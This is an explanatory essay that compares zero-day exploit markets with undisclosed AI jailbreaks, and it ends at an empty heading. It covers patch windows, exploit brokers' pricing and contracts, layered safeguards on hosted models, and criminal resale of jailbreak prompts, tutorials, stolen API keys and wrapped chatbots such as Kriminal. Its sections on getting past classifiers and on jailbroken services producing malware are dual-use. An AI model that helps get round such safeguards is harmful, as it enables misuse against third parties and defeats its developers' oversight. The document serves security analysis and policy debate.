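# Zero-day exploit markets and patch windows as a guide to undisclosed AI jailbreaks

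## Zero-day exploits, jailbreaks and the comparison between them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of such a flaw. Both are called zero-days until someone publicly releases a fix. Governments, criminals and specialist traders have spent decades finding, pricing, hiding and losing zero-days.

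A jailbreak is a way of prompting or using an AI model that gets past its safeguards against misuse. It is undisclosed if the model's developer does not know of it. An undisclosed jailbreak has some of the appeal of a zero-day exploit, because the developer cannot prepare for that particular attack and whoever holds it can choose when to use it. Researchers, developers and governments have begun to borrow the language of software security, and some of its institutions, to deal with undisclosed jailbreaks. This is reasonable, since software has a long record of what people do with secret attacks and AI has hardly any. But that record is a guide to jailbreaks only where they resemble zero-days.

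### The life of a software flaw

A flaw begins when a programmer introduces an exploitable bug into a product. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes what follows as a series of dated events. Attackers find the flaw and exploit it. The vendor, the company that makes the software, also finds it, and the public learns of it. Antivirus firms release signatures that recognise the exploit, the vendor releases a patch, and the owners of affected machines install it. The flaw remains a threat until the last of them has done so. The order of these events can vary. A vendor must find a flaw before patching it, but outsiders can seldom tell whether the vendor or the attackers found it first.

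After a flaw is discovered, someone has to turn it into an exploit that works reliably. The holder can then use the exploit, keep it in a stockpile of undisclosed exploits for later use, or sell it to a broker. Brokers are firms or people who buy exploits from finders and resell them, mostly to governments and their contractors. The finder can instead tell the vendor first and publish only after a fix or an agreed delay, which is called coordinated disclosure. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a talk by Ablon, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, describes a government's decision as a choice to retain or disclose. Zero-days help those who test defences or plan offensive operations, but they also leave platforms less secure.

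An attacker who uses an exploit risks burning it, which happens when the use leads someone to notice the flaw and fix it. Use does not always burn an exploit. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that attacked industrial control systems, combined four zero-days, and Bilge and Dumitras note that another piece of malware had been exploiting one of the four for more than two years before its disclosure. An unused exploit can also be lost through rediscovery, when a second party independently finds the same flaw and reports it.

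A patch turns a zero-day into an N-day, a vulnerability that is public and has a fix but still works on systems that have not installed it. The patch window is the time between a flaw becoming known to the vendor or the public and a fix protecting a given system, so its length differs from one machine to the next. Attacks can be most frequent during this window, because publishing a flaw helps defenders fix it but also shows other attackers where to look. Bilge and Dumitras traced 18 zero-days through data from 11 million computers and found that the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude after disclosure.

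Writers disagree slightly about when the zero-day phase ends. Bilge and Dumitras end it at public disclosure. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated methods for repairing vulnerabilities, ends it when a patch is released, so its definition also includes flaws that are public but unpatched. The patch is the more useful endpoint for a comparison with AI, because an attack keeps working until someone fixes the flaw, whether or not it has been disclosed.

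Open records also cover public events, such as the disclosure of a flaw, far better than private ones, such as a report to the vendor. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined 3,758 vulnerability identifiers for which one open database held evidence of exploitation. It found disclosure dates for 98% of them and dated evidence of a patch for 15.7%. It found no dates for when the vendor was told or when the vendor acknowledged the report. Much of the knowledge about secret exploits is therefore reconstructed from flaws that eventually came to light.

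### The layers around a hosted model

Most people reach the strongest AI models over the internet. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, so users send requests but never have the model itself. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. Because every request to a hosted model passes through machines the developer can monitor, the developer can place defences at several points. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this defence in depth, an old security term. No layer is perfect alone, and the company relies on the combination to make misuse very difficult.

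Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks in June 2026, after a reported jailbreak led to a US export-control order. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was given only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The safeguards are therefore most of what separates the public product from the restricted one.

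Developers first train the model to decline dangerous requests. They then add safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block any they classify as harmful. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that developers can run classifiers on a model's activations, the internal signals it produces while it works. A harmful request then has to get past several systems at once.

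Classifiers have to draw a line somewhere, and in security work the line runs through activities that attackers and defenders share. In a later post on Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes:

- prohibited uses, such as building ransomware
- high-risk work that security professionals also do, such as writing exploits
- low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find
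- benign tasks, such as debugging

The classifiers aim to block the first two classes, and they deliberately block a large fraction of the third. Anthropic calls this extra coverage the safety margin. It causes more refusals for honest users, but a prompt that barely gets past the classifier tends to fall within the margin, where it does little damage.

Access controls determine which safeguards apply to each user. In a 2025 document on its protections, Anthropic described exempting some users from its classifiers' restrictions on model output after staff had manually checked their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security.

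The remaining layer is review after the fact, which matters most to anyone who hopes to keep a jailbreak secret. It doesn't have to block a request, so an attacker can succeed and still lose the method a week later. The same 2025 document mentions more powerful classifiers that run offline and look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. For Fable 5, the company went further and required 30-day retention of customer data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* concedes that this policy has real downsides with customers, and justifies it as a way to research and mitigate jailbreaks.

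None of this keeps everybody out. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies reported that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. The time required had grown, from about ten minutes for one model to over seven hours for another released six months later. It also varied widely by type of request. On one model, the team took around five hours for a request involving biological misuse, which is closely guarded, and around ten minutes for other harmful requests. These figures date from the time of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they are no guide to current models, and Davies called time-to-break a rough metric. The variation between requests is the more useful finding, because it means no single figure can describe how hard a model is to jailbreak.

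### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

People use the word "jailbreak" for things that differ greatly in importance. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers but reaches only the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous behaviour just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

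There is less agreement on how wide a range a universal jailbreak must cover. Anthropic's statement on Fable 5 refers to a wide range of cyber capabilities, all within one field. CNAS describes the same added text working on many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a prompt from the early days of ChatGPT that users could attach to almost any question. Davies instead defines a universal jailbreak as a recipe that consistently yields accurate harmful information through a process that needs many exchanges with the model, whereas a one-off gets the model to say something toxic once. Davies's definition probably matters most for a serious attacker, because a serious project has many steps and a method that fails at the fourth is of limited use.

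*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on which the comparison with stockpiles draws heavily, uses the term "jailbreak" more broadly. It counts any technique for extracting harmful work from a model, including elaborate systems that split a harmful task among several AI agents. A jailbreak in this sense may be a substantial piece of engineering, with building and maintenance costs, and no single prompt would reveal it.

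Even the existence of a jailbreak can be disputed. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken it by prompting. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported Anthropic's reply that this was not a real jailbreak. The existence of a software exploit is usually easier to settle, because people can test whether it runs on the target.

### Matching the roles

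| In software | With an AI model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Jailbreak | An exploit attacks the victim's system; a jailbreak unlocks a tool for use on someone else |
| Vendor | Developer | The vendor's product often runs on customers' machines; a hosted model runs on servers the developer or its partner controls |
| Patch | Classifier update | A patch corrects faulty code; an update shifts a boundary, and may block more honest requests |
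| Unpatched machine | Open-weight copy | The machine's owner would normally want the fix; the holder of the copy may not |

The patch row favours the defender of a hosted model. When the developer deploys a new classifier, it applies to every user at once, and users don't have to install anything. The N-day phase, which is long and active in software, therefore almost disappears. Preparing the update can still be slow. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules that guide Fable 5's biology classifier, mainly to let more harmless questions through.

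However, developers fix only their own models. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs. If a method works on models from several companies and only one company hears about it, the others' models remain vulnerable, much like unpatched machines.

Open-weight models are even harder to protect. An attacker who can change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can remove any guardrails, and Davies saw much less progress on defending these models than on closed ones. Developers also can't patch a downloaded copy unless its owner installs the update. Someone with such a copy has little need for an undisclosed jailbreak, so jailbreaks are worth keeping secret only for hosted models, and only while those models can do something that open-weight ones cannot.

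### Target and tool

The most important difference is in the top row of the table. Someone who uses an exploit attacks a flaw in the victim's own system, whereas someone who uses a jailbreak has only unlocked a tool on a developer's servers. To attack anyone, they must still use that tool against a third party, who may never have heard of the model.

A hospital can close an exploit by installing a patch, but it cannot close a jailbreak in another company's model, although its own defences still apply to whatever the model helped to produce. The model's developer can read the requests but may never see what the attacker does with the answers, so the hospital and the developer each have only part of the evidence.

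An exploit for a phone is worth roughly as much as access to the phone, whereas a jailbreak is worth the difference between what the unlocked model can do and what the attacker could have done without it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but the same result today would give an attacker nothing because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore lose its value even if nobody fixes it. It can also gain value if it carries over to a more capable model, whereas stored exploits seldom become more powerful.

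Each kind of secret can also lead to the other. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak that unlocked those abilities in Fable 5 could give its holder a supply of zero-days.

Some attacks on AI resemble ordinary hacking in that the victim is the model's owner. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists stealing a model, tampering with its training data, and exploiting bugs in the software that runs it. Lessons from computer security apply more directly to these attacks than to jailbreaks.

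### Who draws the comparison, and for what

People compare jailbreaks with zero-days for different reasons. Some worry about a hidden stockpile of jailbreaks. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that safeguards may look stronger than they are, because strategic attackers could be saving their best methods for more capable models. Its author thinks it "reasonably likely" that some very well-funded groups are already stockpiling. The argument is based on incentives and a simple model of when attackers benefit from waiting, not on the discovery of an actual stockpile.

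Others want institutions for reporting jailbreaks like those that software security built for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, propose a body similar to CERT/CC, a coordination centre that since 1988 has taken in reports of vulnerabilities, brokered fixes among the affected vendors and then published advisories. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, examines how far approaches from cyber security can reduce the risks of AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that both organisations saw promise in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses.

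Anthropic draws the comparison for a more administrative purpose. It wants a common severity scale for jailbreaks, like the one that already exists for software vulnerabilities. In a footnote to its June post, it acknowledges that no software is immune to vulnerabilities, but says that in general these are "more straightforwardly discovered and patched" than jailbreaks. One reason, according to CSET, is that a machine-learning model is shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, so its weaknesses are often harder to identify precisely than those of ordinary software, though they can be easy to exploit. CNAS adds that a model only approximates the boundary between what it should refuse and what it should answer, and no approximation generalises perfectly.

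Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful about repair, since some techniques let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides may be right, because a developer could quickly block each jailbreak it learns of while there are always more to find. Defenders would then never be finished, and stockpilers couldn't count on any particular jailbreak continuing to work.

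The comparison can also work for one purpose and fail for another. An office modelled on CERT/CC might be useful even if nobody hoards jailbreaks, and a severity scale doesn't depend on what attackers keep in reserve. The fear of stockpiles, however, depends on whether an attacker with money, skill and patience, such as an intelligence service or a well-run criminal group, would hoard jailbreaks, buy them, ration them or simply use them.

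## How zero-day exploits are bought and sold

Someone who finds a zero-day can offer it to the vendor, to a government or to criminals. The vendor wants to fix the flaw. The other buyers usually want to use it, so they pay the finder both for the exploit and for keeping it secret from the vendor.

### Three kinds of buyer

Vendors buy flaws through bug bounties. Apple raised its top payment to $2 million in 2025 (Ellis, *What Is a Bug Worth?*, 2026). Some security firms also buy flaws and report them to the vendor. One, the Zero Day Initiative, bought 82 in 2006. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) lists payments of $2,000 to $10,000 from such programmes. Miller, who had spent five years at the US National Security Agency and had tried to sell two exploits, considered these programmes fairly safe and quick, but thought a researcher might earn orders of magnitude more elsewhere.

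Governments buy directly or through contractors and brokers. An interviewee in The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) said that $100,000 for a good exploit is small change to a government that fires missiles worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a stranger can't easily sell to these customers. In Ellis's paraphrase, Mark Dowd said that his former company, which sold to governments, accepted new customers only through introductions from existing ones. Even agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had to convince the company that they would handle its exploits carefully.

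Criminals trade exploits on forums and, increasingly, in private channels. According to BI.ZONE, a Russian security firm cited in CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026), exploits for known flaws in web software typically cost $500 to $10,000, while zero-days for corporate equipment start at $50,000 and can exceed $100,000. The more customers a seller is willing to supply, the lower the price. CNews' *Эксплоит для RD Web Access продают в даркнете за $200 тысяч* (2026) reported that one exploit was on offer for $200,000 and that a spying group had presumably paid $80,000 for an exploit for WinRAR, a file-compression program.

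Few of these customers specifically need a zero-day. Ellis points out that a ransomware gang will use a stolen password or an N-day if it gives the same access, which limits what the gang will pay for a zero-day. Some government customers buy the result of a hack instead of the exploit. The Chinese contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into, according to a US indictment that Ellis cites.

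### Selling a secret

The main difficulty with selling an exploit is that the buyer wants to see it first, and a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. If the seller refuses to show it, the buyer can't tell whether it works or even exists.

Even a description of a flaw can give too much away. In Miller's example, a seller mentions that a flaw affects every version of a program after a certain release. The buyer can then compare that release with the one before it and look for the flaw among the changes. Running the exploit for the buyer is also risky. If the seller provides the target computer, the buyer may suspect it is rigged. If the buyer provides it, they can record the attack.

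Miller suggested meeting in person. The buyer would install the software on the seller's hardware, watch the exploit work, and let the seller take the hardware home. He admitted that this was slow and expensive, and that a skilled seller could still cheat. A seller can also publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, to prove later that they had the exploit on a given date. That settles who had it first, but it doesn't stop the buyer from using the exploit. The seller's last resort is to threaten to announce the flaw, which would make the exploit worthless to both sides.

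Miller's own sales show how these problems combine. In 2006, a US government organisation agreed to pay him $80,000 for a Linux exploit if it worked on a particular version. He handed it over for testing. Two weeks later the organisation was still testing it, and Miller had neither the money nor sole possession of the exploit. He posted a hash on a public mailing list and then accepted $50,000, whether or not the exploit worked on that version. He also suspected he had asked for too little, because the organisation had agreed to $80,000 so quickly.

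Miller's other attempt failed because it took too long. In January 2007, an acquaintance found a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint and asked him to help sell it. Miller guessed that it might be worth $50,000 to a government or $20,000 to a company, received offers as low as $5,000, and settled on $12,000. Before he could complete the sale, he learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw, 24 days after its discovery.

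Buyers also risk paying for an exploit when the flaw has already been patched. Kundu reported in *Hackers are selling a critical Windows zero-day exploit for $220,000* (2026) that a forum seller was asking that price for a Windows "zero-day" in March 2026, but Microsoft had fixed the flaw the month before.

Outsiders can't easily tell good offers from bad ones. BI.ZONE studied criminal adverts from January to October 2026 and could compare 70% of them with public records. Of those, 77% still had no matching public description by November, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). Criminals may be good at keeping secrets, or some of the exploits may never have existed. Antipov's *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (2026) observed that the researchers offered no independent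 confirmation of the sellers' claims.

### One sale from offer to maintenance

The best public record of ordinary exploit deals comes from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. In 2015, someone broke into its systems and leaked its email archive. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, used the emails to reconstruct the company's dealings with its suppliers and found that most of these dealings resembled any other technology purchase.

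In October 2013, a Russian freelancer named Vitaliy Toropov offered Hacking Team six exploits for browser software. The company chose one for Adobe Flash, then a very common browser plug-in, for $45,000. It had three days to check that the exploit worked on the advertised targets. The company proposed flying Toropov to Milan to watch the tests, but he let it test remotely, trusting it with the exploit before it had paid. Both sides had reason to deal fairly. Toropov had reported dozens of flaws through public programmes, which showed Hacking Team that he was competent, and he could hope to sell to it again. He eventually sold it three exploits.

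A test is useful only if the buyer and seller have agreed on what the exploit should do. Hacking Team bought an Adobe Reader exploit through Netragard, an American broker, for $80,500 and found that it failed on one version of Windows. Netragard replied that the specification did not include that version. The developer offered to add it for another $30,000.

The parties also have to agree on whether the sale is exclusive. Toropov charged about three times as much for exclusive sales, and Hacking Team bought non-exclusively, so other customers were probably using the same exploits. Another broker offered a Firefox exploit for $105,000 exclusively or $84,000 non-exclusively, a discount of only 20%. Exclusivity always depends partly on trust because, as Miller pointed out, sellers still know about the flaw afterwards, and a buyer can rarely prove that a seller has told someone else.

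Payment in instalments eases this problem. Hacking Team paid Toropov $20,000 at first, then $15,000 and $10,000 over the next two months, on condition that Adobe had not patched the flaw. The Register described a similar scheme among brokers, with half paid at once, a quarter after 30 days and the last quarter after another 30. The schedule limits the buyer's loss if the flaw is patched early. It also discourages the seller from secretly reselling the exploit, because every extra user makes it more likely that someone will notice the attack and that the remaining payments will stop. After the final instalment, only the risk to the seller's reputation discourages resale.

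Toropov later asked for full payment in advance and offered to replace any exploit that stopped working within two months. Hacking Team preferred to pay in instalments. When Adobe patched the third exploit within a month of its sale, Toropov supplied another one for free.

Many exploits also need maintenance. An ordinary software update can break an exploit even when the vendor doesn't know about the flaw, so a customer who wants lasting access has to buy ongoing checks and repairs along with the exploit. Ellis estimates that on the best-defended targets, maintenance costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months. He gives the example of a $7 million exploit that needs $200,000 of work a month, or $2.4 million a year.

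Brokers make such deals easier because they work repeatedly with both buyers and sellers. Maor Shwartz, founder of the brokerage Q-recon, disclosed that his firm charged 17% on sales to companies and 15% on sales to governments. His customers paid nothing in advance. They had about two weeks to test an exploit, paid part of the price once it passed, and spread the rest over three to six months. Brokers also protect their position as middlemen. For example, Netragard's contract did not require the firm to name its developers and barred the buyer from recruiting them for a year after the contract ended.

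A broker can also conceal the real buyer. Netragard said it sold only to American customers, but it knowingly supplied Hacking Team through a US company acting as a proxy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs*, Netragard's head, Adriel Desautels, quit brokering when he realised he couldn't tell who he was really selling to. Tsyrklevich adds that Desautels later resumed it.

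Someone selling a jailbreak would face the same problem of proving that it works, and testing it would be harder. Hacking Team could test a Flash exploit on its own computers without Adobe learning anything. A jailbreak of a hosted model can only be tested where the developer can see it, so every demonstration could expose it.

### Advertised prices

Brokers used to keep their prices private. *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* (Security Affairs) reports that Zerodium published a list in 2015, and that its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, joked that the first rule of the business was never to discuss prices publicly. Later offers attracted wider attention. Fortune (2016) presented hacking an iPhone as a way to become a millionaire, and Paganini (2019) covered the first Zerodium list on which Android exploits cost more than iPhone ones.

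Competitors followed, including Crowdfense, which sells zero-days to governments. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* described the company's 2024 list. The Russian broker Operation Zero announces offers on the social network X, including one covered in SecurityWeek's *Russian Firm Offers $4 Million for Telegram Exploits*. Newer buyers include a firm in the United Arab Emirates, covered in Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025), and IRIS C2, covered in *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup*.

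The largest sums are for full chains, sets of exploits that together give complete control of a device. A zero-click exploit works without any action by the victim, while a one-click exploit requires an action such as opening a link.

| Date | Buyer | Exploit wanted | Advertised maximum | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | Android phone | $100,000 | Security Affairs |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone, full access | $1.5 million, up from $500,000 | Fortune |
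| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android, zero-click chain | $2.5 million | Paganini |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | Phone, full chain | $20 million | Ellis |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $7 million | SC Media |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Zero-click by text message | $9 million | Ellis |
| March 2025 | Operation Zero | Telegram, full chain | $4 million | SecurityWeek |
| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | Any phone, by text message | $20 million | Red Hot Cyber |
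| 2026 | IRIS C2 | Major platforms | $7 million | *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* |

Much of the variation in price depends on the target. When Zerodium tripled its iPhone offer in 2016, Bekrar said that sophisticated exploits for the iPhone's new operating system were about 7.5 times harder to achieve than those for Android. Buyers also offer much less for exploits that require the victim to do something. For Telegram, Operation Zero offered up to $500,000 for a one-click exploit and up to $1.5 million for a zero-click one.

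Reliability also matters, and some brokers refuse unfinished work. Operation Zero does not accept code that merely demonstrates a flaw, or anything the finder has already sold, according to Halcyon's *Russian Operation Zero (OpZero) Specializes in Acquiring Zero-Day Exploits*. Sellers also advertise how long an exploit is likely to last. Netragard's catalogue described some flaws as impossible to reach through fuzzing, a common automated way to find bugs, suggesting that others would not find them soon.

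These lists are poor evidence of what sellers are paid. They give maximums for work that few people can do, and they are also advertisements. IRIS C2's parent company had registered as a federal contractor but did not appear to be working on any direct government contracts. Listed prices can also be too low. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, claimed Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their lists showed. He said his own firm's record offers might be temporary, according to Cyber Security News.

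The Hacking Team emails show that actual deals were more modest. The company paid Toropov $124,000 for three exploits, not counting the free replacement. It negotiated a Windows exploit down from $150,000 to $95,000, then apparently never completed the purchase. Many exploits in brokers' catalogues never sold. But Hacking Team was a second-rate customer, because many suppliers dealt only with governments, so its prices are weak evidence about the top of the market. Desautels told the company that an exclusive iPhone exploit could cost more than $1 million.

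### The Williams case

US court records provide a rare view of more expensive deals. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that sells exploits only to the US government and its allies. Over three years, he stole at least eight exploit components from Trenchant and sold them to Operation Zero.

Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* describes the contracts. Williams made contact in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and signed a first contract for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. In December 2023 he signed another for $2 million, consistent with a bounty the broker had advertised that September. In June 2025 he agreed to a $500,000 sale, to be paid as $300,000 first and two later payments of $100,000. The contracts generally provided for a payment once the broker had confirmed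 that the code worked, and more if it kept working. One included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. These terms are much the same as Hacking Team's, even though the exploits were stolen and the seller was using a false name.

The contracts were worth more than $4 million in total, or over $500,000 per component on average. Williams received just over $1.3 million upfront, according to court records, which don't show whether he was paid any more. Ellis divides the $1.3 million by eight and compares the result, about $162,000, with Operation Zero's advertised maximum of $20 million. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the $20 million was for a full phone chain and Williams sold components. The $2 million contract also suggests that an advertised price can be genuine. But Williams may have collected less than a third of the agreed total, so contract prices can be misleading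 too.

Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams became general manager that month, and the company had him oversee the internal inquiry. He knew the FBI was investigating when he made the June 2025 sale, and he confessed when agents confronted him that August. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. She also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, and luxury items including watches. Williams admitted that his thefts had cost Trenchant $35 million, although the basis for this figure is unclear, according to Zero Day.

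The case also shows how little control anyone keeps over an exploit after selling it. Trenchant's customers thought that only they and their allies had the tools. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, and he later sold the Russian firm at least one more tool. US officials say that Operation Zero resold some of the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

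On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and several associates. The associates included Advance Security Solutions, apparently the firm that had offered $20 million for phone exploits six months earlier.

### What keeps prices high

Prices in the millions depend first on scarcity, and good exploits can be scarce even when many mediocre ones are for sale. In 2019 Zerodium cut its offer for a one-click iPhone exploit from $1.5 million to $1 million. Bekrar told reporters this was because so many researchers had turned to iPhones that they had "flooded" the market, according to 9to5Mac. Crowdfense's director agreed that more iPhone exploits were for sale, but told Vice that not all of them were "intelligence-grade".

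AI may be producing a similar split. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reported that the security firm XBOW used AI to help build a three-flaw Chrome exploit chain in six days. The outlet valued the chain at $250,000, and Google has since fixed the flaws. Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, argues that flaws anyone can find with a public model lose their value almost immediately, while those the models miss gain value. His evidence is that top advertised prices rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million. He works for a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, and advertised maximums are weak evidence, but BI.ZONE also found criminal prices holding steady in August 2026. So far, cheaper discovery does not seem to have lowered the price of the best exploits.

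An exploit must also keep working long enough to be worth its price. Buyers who spread payments over two to six months evidently expect many exploits to last that long. Some last much longer, such as Toropov's second Flash exploit, which was sold in January 2014 and stayed secret until the 2015 leak. A buyer would have less reason to pay such sums for a jailbreak that the AI's developer might block within days.

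Exclusivity is harder to secure. Vlcek calls it the entire source of a vulnerability's value, but a contract can only encourage it. The problem would be worse for a jailbreak of a hosted model, since one careless customer could expose it and make it useless to all the others.

Finally, sellers need some legal protection and customers with large budgets, and governments provide both. The Italian government gave Hacking Team broad permission to export its products, and Trenchant could lawfully sell the US government the same kind of tools that Williams went to prison for selling. Legal protection depends on the country, so Operation Zero can advertise openly in Russia while under American sanctions. Sellers without legal protection have few remedies when a deal goes wrong. Williams had signed written contracts, but he could hardly have sued for the balance under his alias, John Taylor.

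## What is sold in the trade in jailbreaks

Criminals also trade in jailbreaks, but at much lower prices. In August 2026, a month's access to a jailbroken chatbot cost $12.99. Customers pay for a chatbot that answers harmful requests and never need to see the jailbreak itself. The seller has to keep the chatbot working.

ReliaQuest, a security firm that studies criminal forums, describes a broad market in access to AI. Sellers offer jailbreak prompts, discounted accounts and subscriptions to "dark" chatbots, and forum members share lists of models without safeguards.

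### Prompts, tutorials and accounts

The simplest product is a prompt that the customer uses on a hosted model. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) quotes a forum user who said that Telegram channels and bots were selling such prompts cheaply. On 8 June 2026, a Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but gave no prices. ZeroFox did not report testing any of these jailbreaks.

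Some people give jailbreaks away. On 10 June, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5, a Russian-speaking forum user claimed to have bypassed its restrictions on security topics, and posted the complete jailbreak with a demonstration. Someone with a new iPhone exploit probably wouldn't publish it for free. The jailbreak may have unlocked little of value, or the poster may have wanted a reputation more than money.

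Another Russian-speaking seller, known as Trim, gave away jailbreak methods to build a reputation. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a detailed tutorial on jailbreaking Claude Opus that Trim posted on a criminal forum in March 2026. Trim claimed to depend on these methods for income but said that a newcomer had to earn the forum's trust.

Attackers also need accounts, because developers can ban users they catch. Trim directed readers to a Telegram reseller offering Claude API keys for $4. An API key is a code that lets a program use a hosted model and charges the use to an account. Sophos, another security firm, has seen forum sellers offer keys for ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok.

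Some of the accounts on sale are probably stolen. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined data taken by malware from 5,871 computers and released on Telegram in August 2026. The data contained thousands of valid session tokens (which keep a user logged in) for major technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys.

A stolen account usually has the same safeguards as any other, so its buyer still needs a jailbreak. The main advantages of a stolen account are that someone else pays the bill and the buyer can easily replace the account after a ban.

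### Subscriptions and finished tools

Kriminal is the clearest example of a subscription built on a jailbreak, although its operators advertise it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". It has an ordinary website that anyone can find through Google. Paid plans run from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800, and customers can also pay 10 cents a message.

ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* concluded that Kriminal's operators own no model. They attach a jailbreak prompt to each customer's request, send it to a legitimate provider and sell the answer. Researchers at ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, read the code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor. The code listed Grok as the main model, along with the companies from which Kriminal rents its other services.

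The evidence about Grok is fairly strong because the chatbot also named Grok when the researchers asked which model it used. The code lists Claude too, but Todd notes in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that nothing else confirmed this. The website claims 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or only eight messages per user, but these numbers are also unverified.

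xAI's terms prohibit both jailbreaking and reselling the model's output. When SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) appeared on 19 August, neither company had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts involved. ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only part of the operation. This is less true of xAI, which receives the requests themselves. If each one contains the same jailbreak prompt, xAI should be able to search for it.

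By June 2026, three months after the tutorial, Trim had built and was promoting AI Pentest Checker, a tool that scans websites for flaws and writes a report. It combined Claude Opus 4.8 with GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 14 conventional scanning tools. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners to help make money from the tool, but Maor gives no price.

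Customers would be paying for the work of combining the models and scanners into a convenient tool, although *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the jailbreaks as the tool's core. Anyone on the forum could already have copied Trim's methods from the tutorial.

### Services that need no jailbreak

Luciferus, an uncensored AI service that competes with jailbroken models, appeared on the hacking forum Exploit on 24 August 2026. Its seller asked $35 to $75 a month on the forum, while its website listed plans from $22 to $47.14. The advert claimed that the service had its own model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Sophos could not verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service used Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative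 to ChatGPT and Claude*).

If that is right, Luciferus is harder for its model's developer to shut down than Kriminal is. Alibaba cannot withdraw a copy of Qwen that someone has already downloaded, whereas xAI can close Kriminal's accounts or block its jailbreak. Sophos directly asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple piece of malware and received source code, but its researchers did not run the code, so its quality is unknown.

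Earlier services charged more. SC Media reported that sellers were marketing jailbroken models as WormGPT and FraudGPT for up to $5,000. Claremont Graduate University (2025) warned that many such products were elaborate scams or resold access to ordinary chatbots. Some sellers promised anonymity but logged everything their customers typed. According to the security firm Rapid7, FraudGPT has since moved towards reselling jailbroken commercial models.

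### Where the trade takes place

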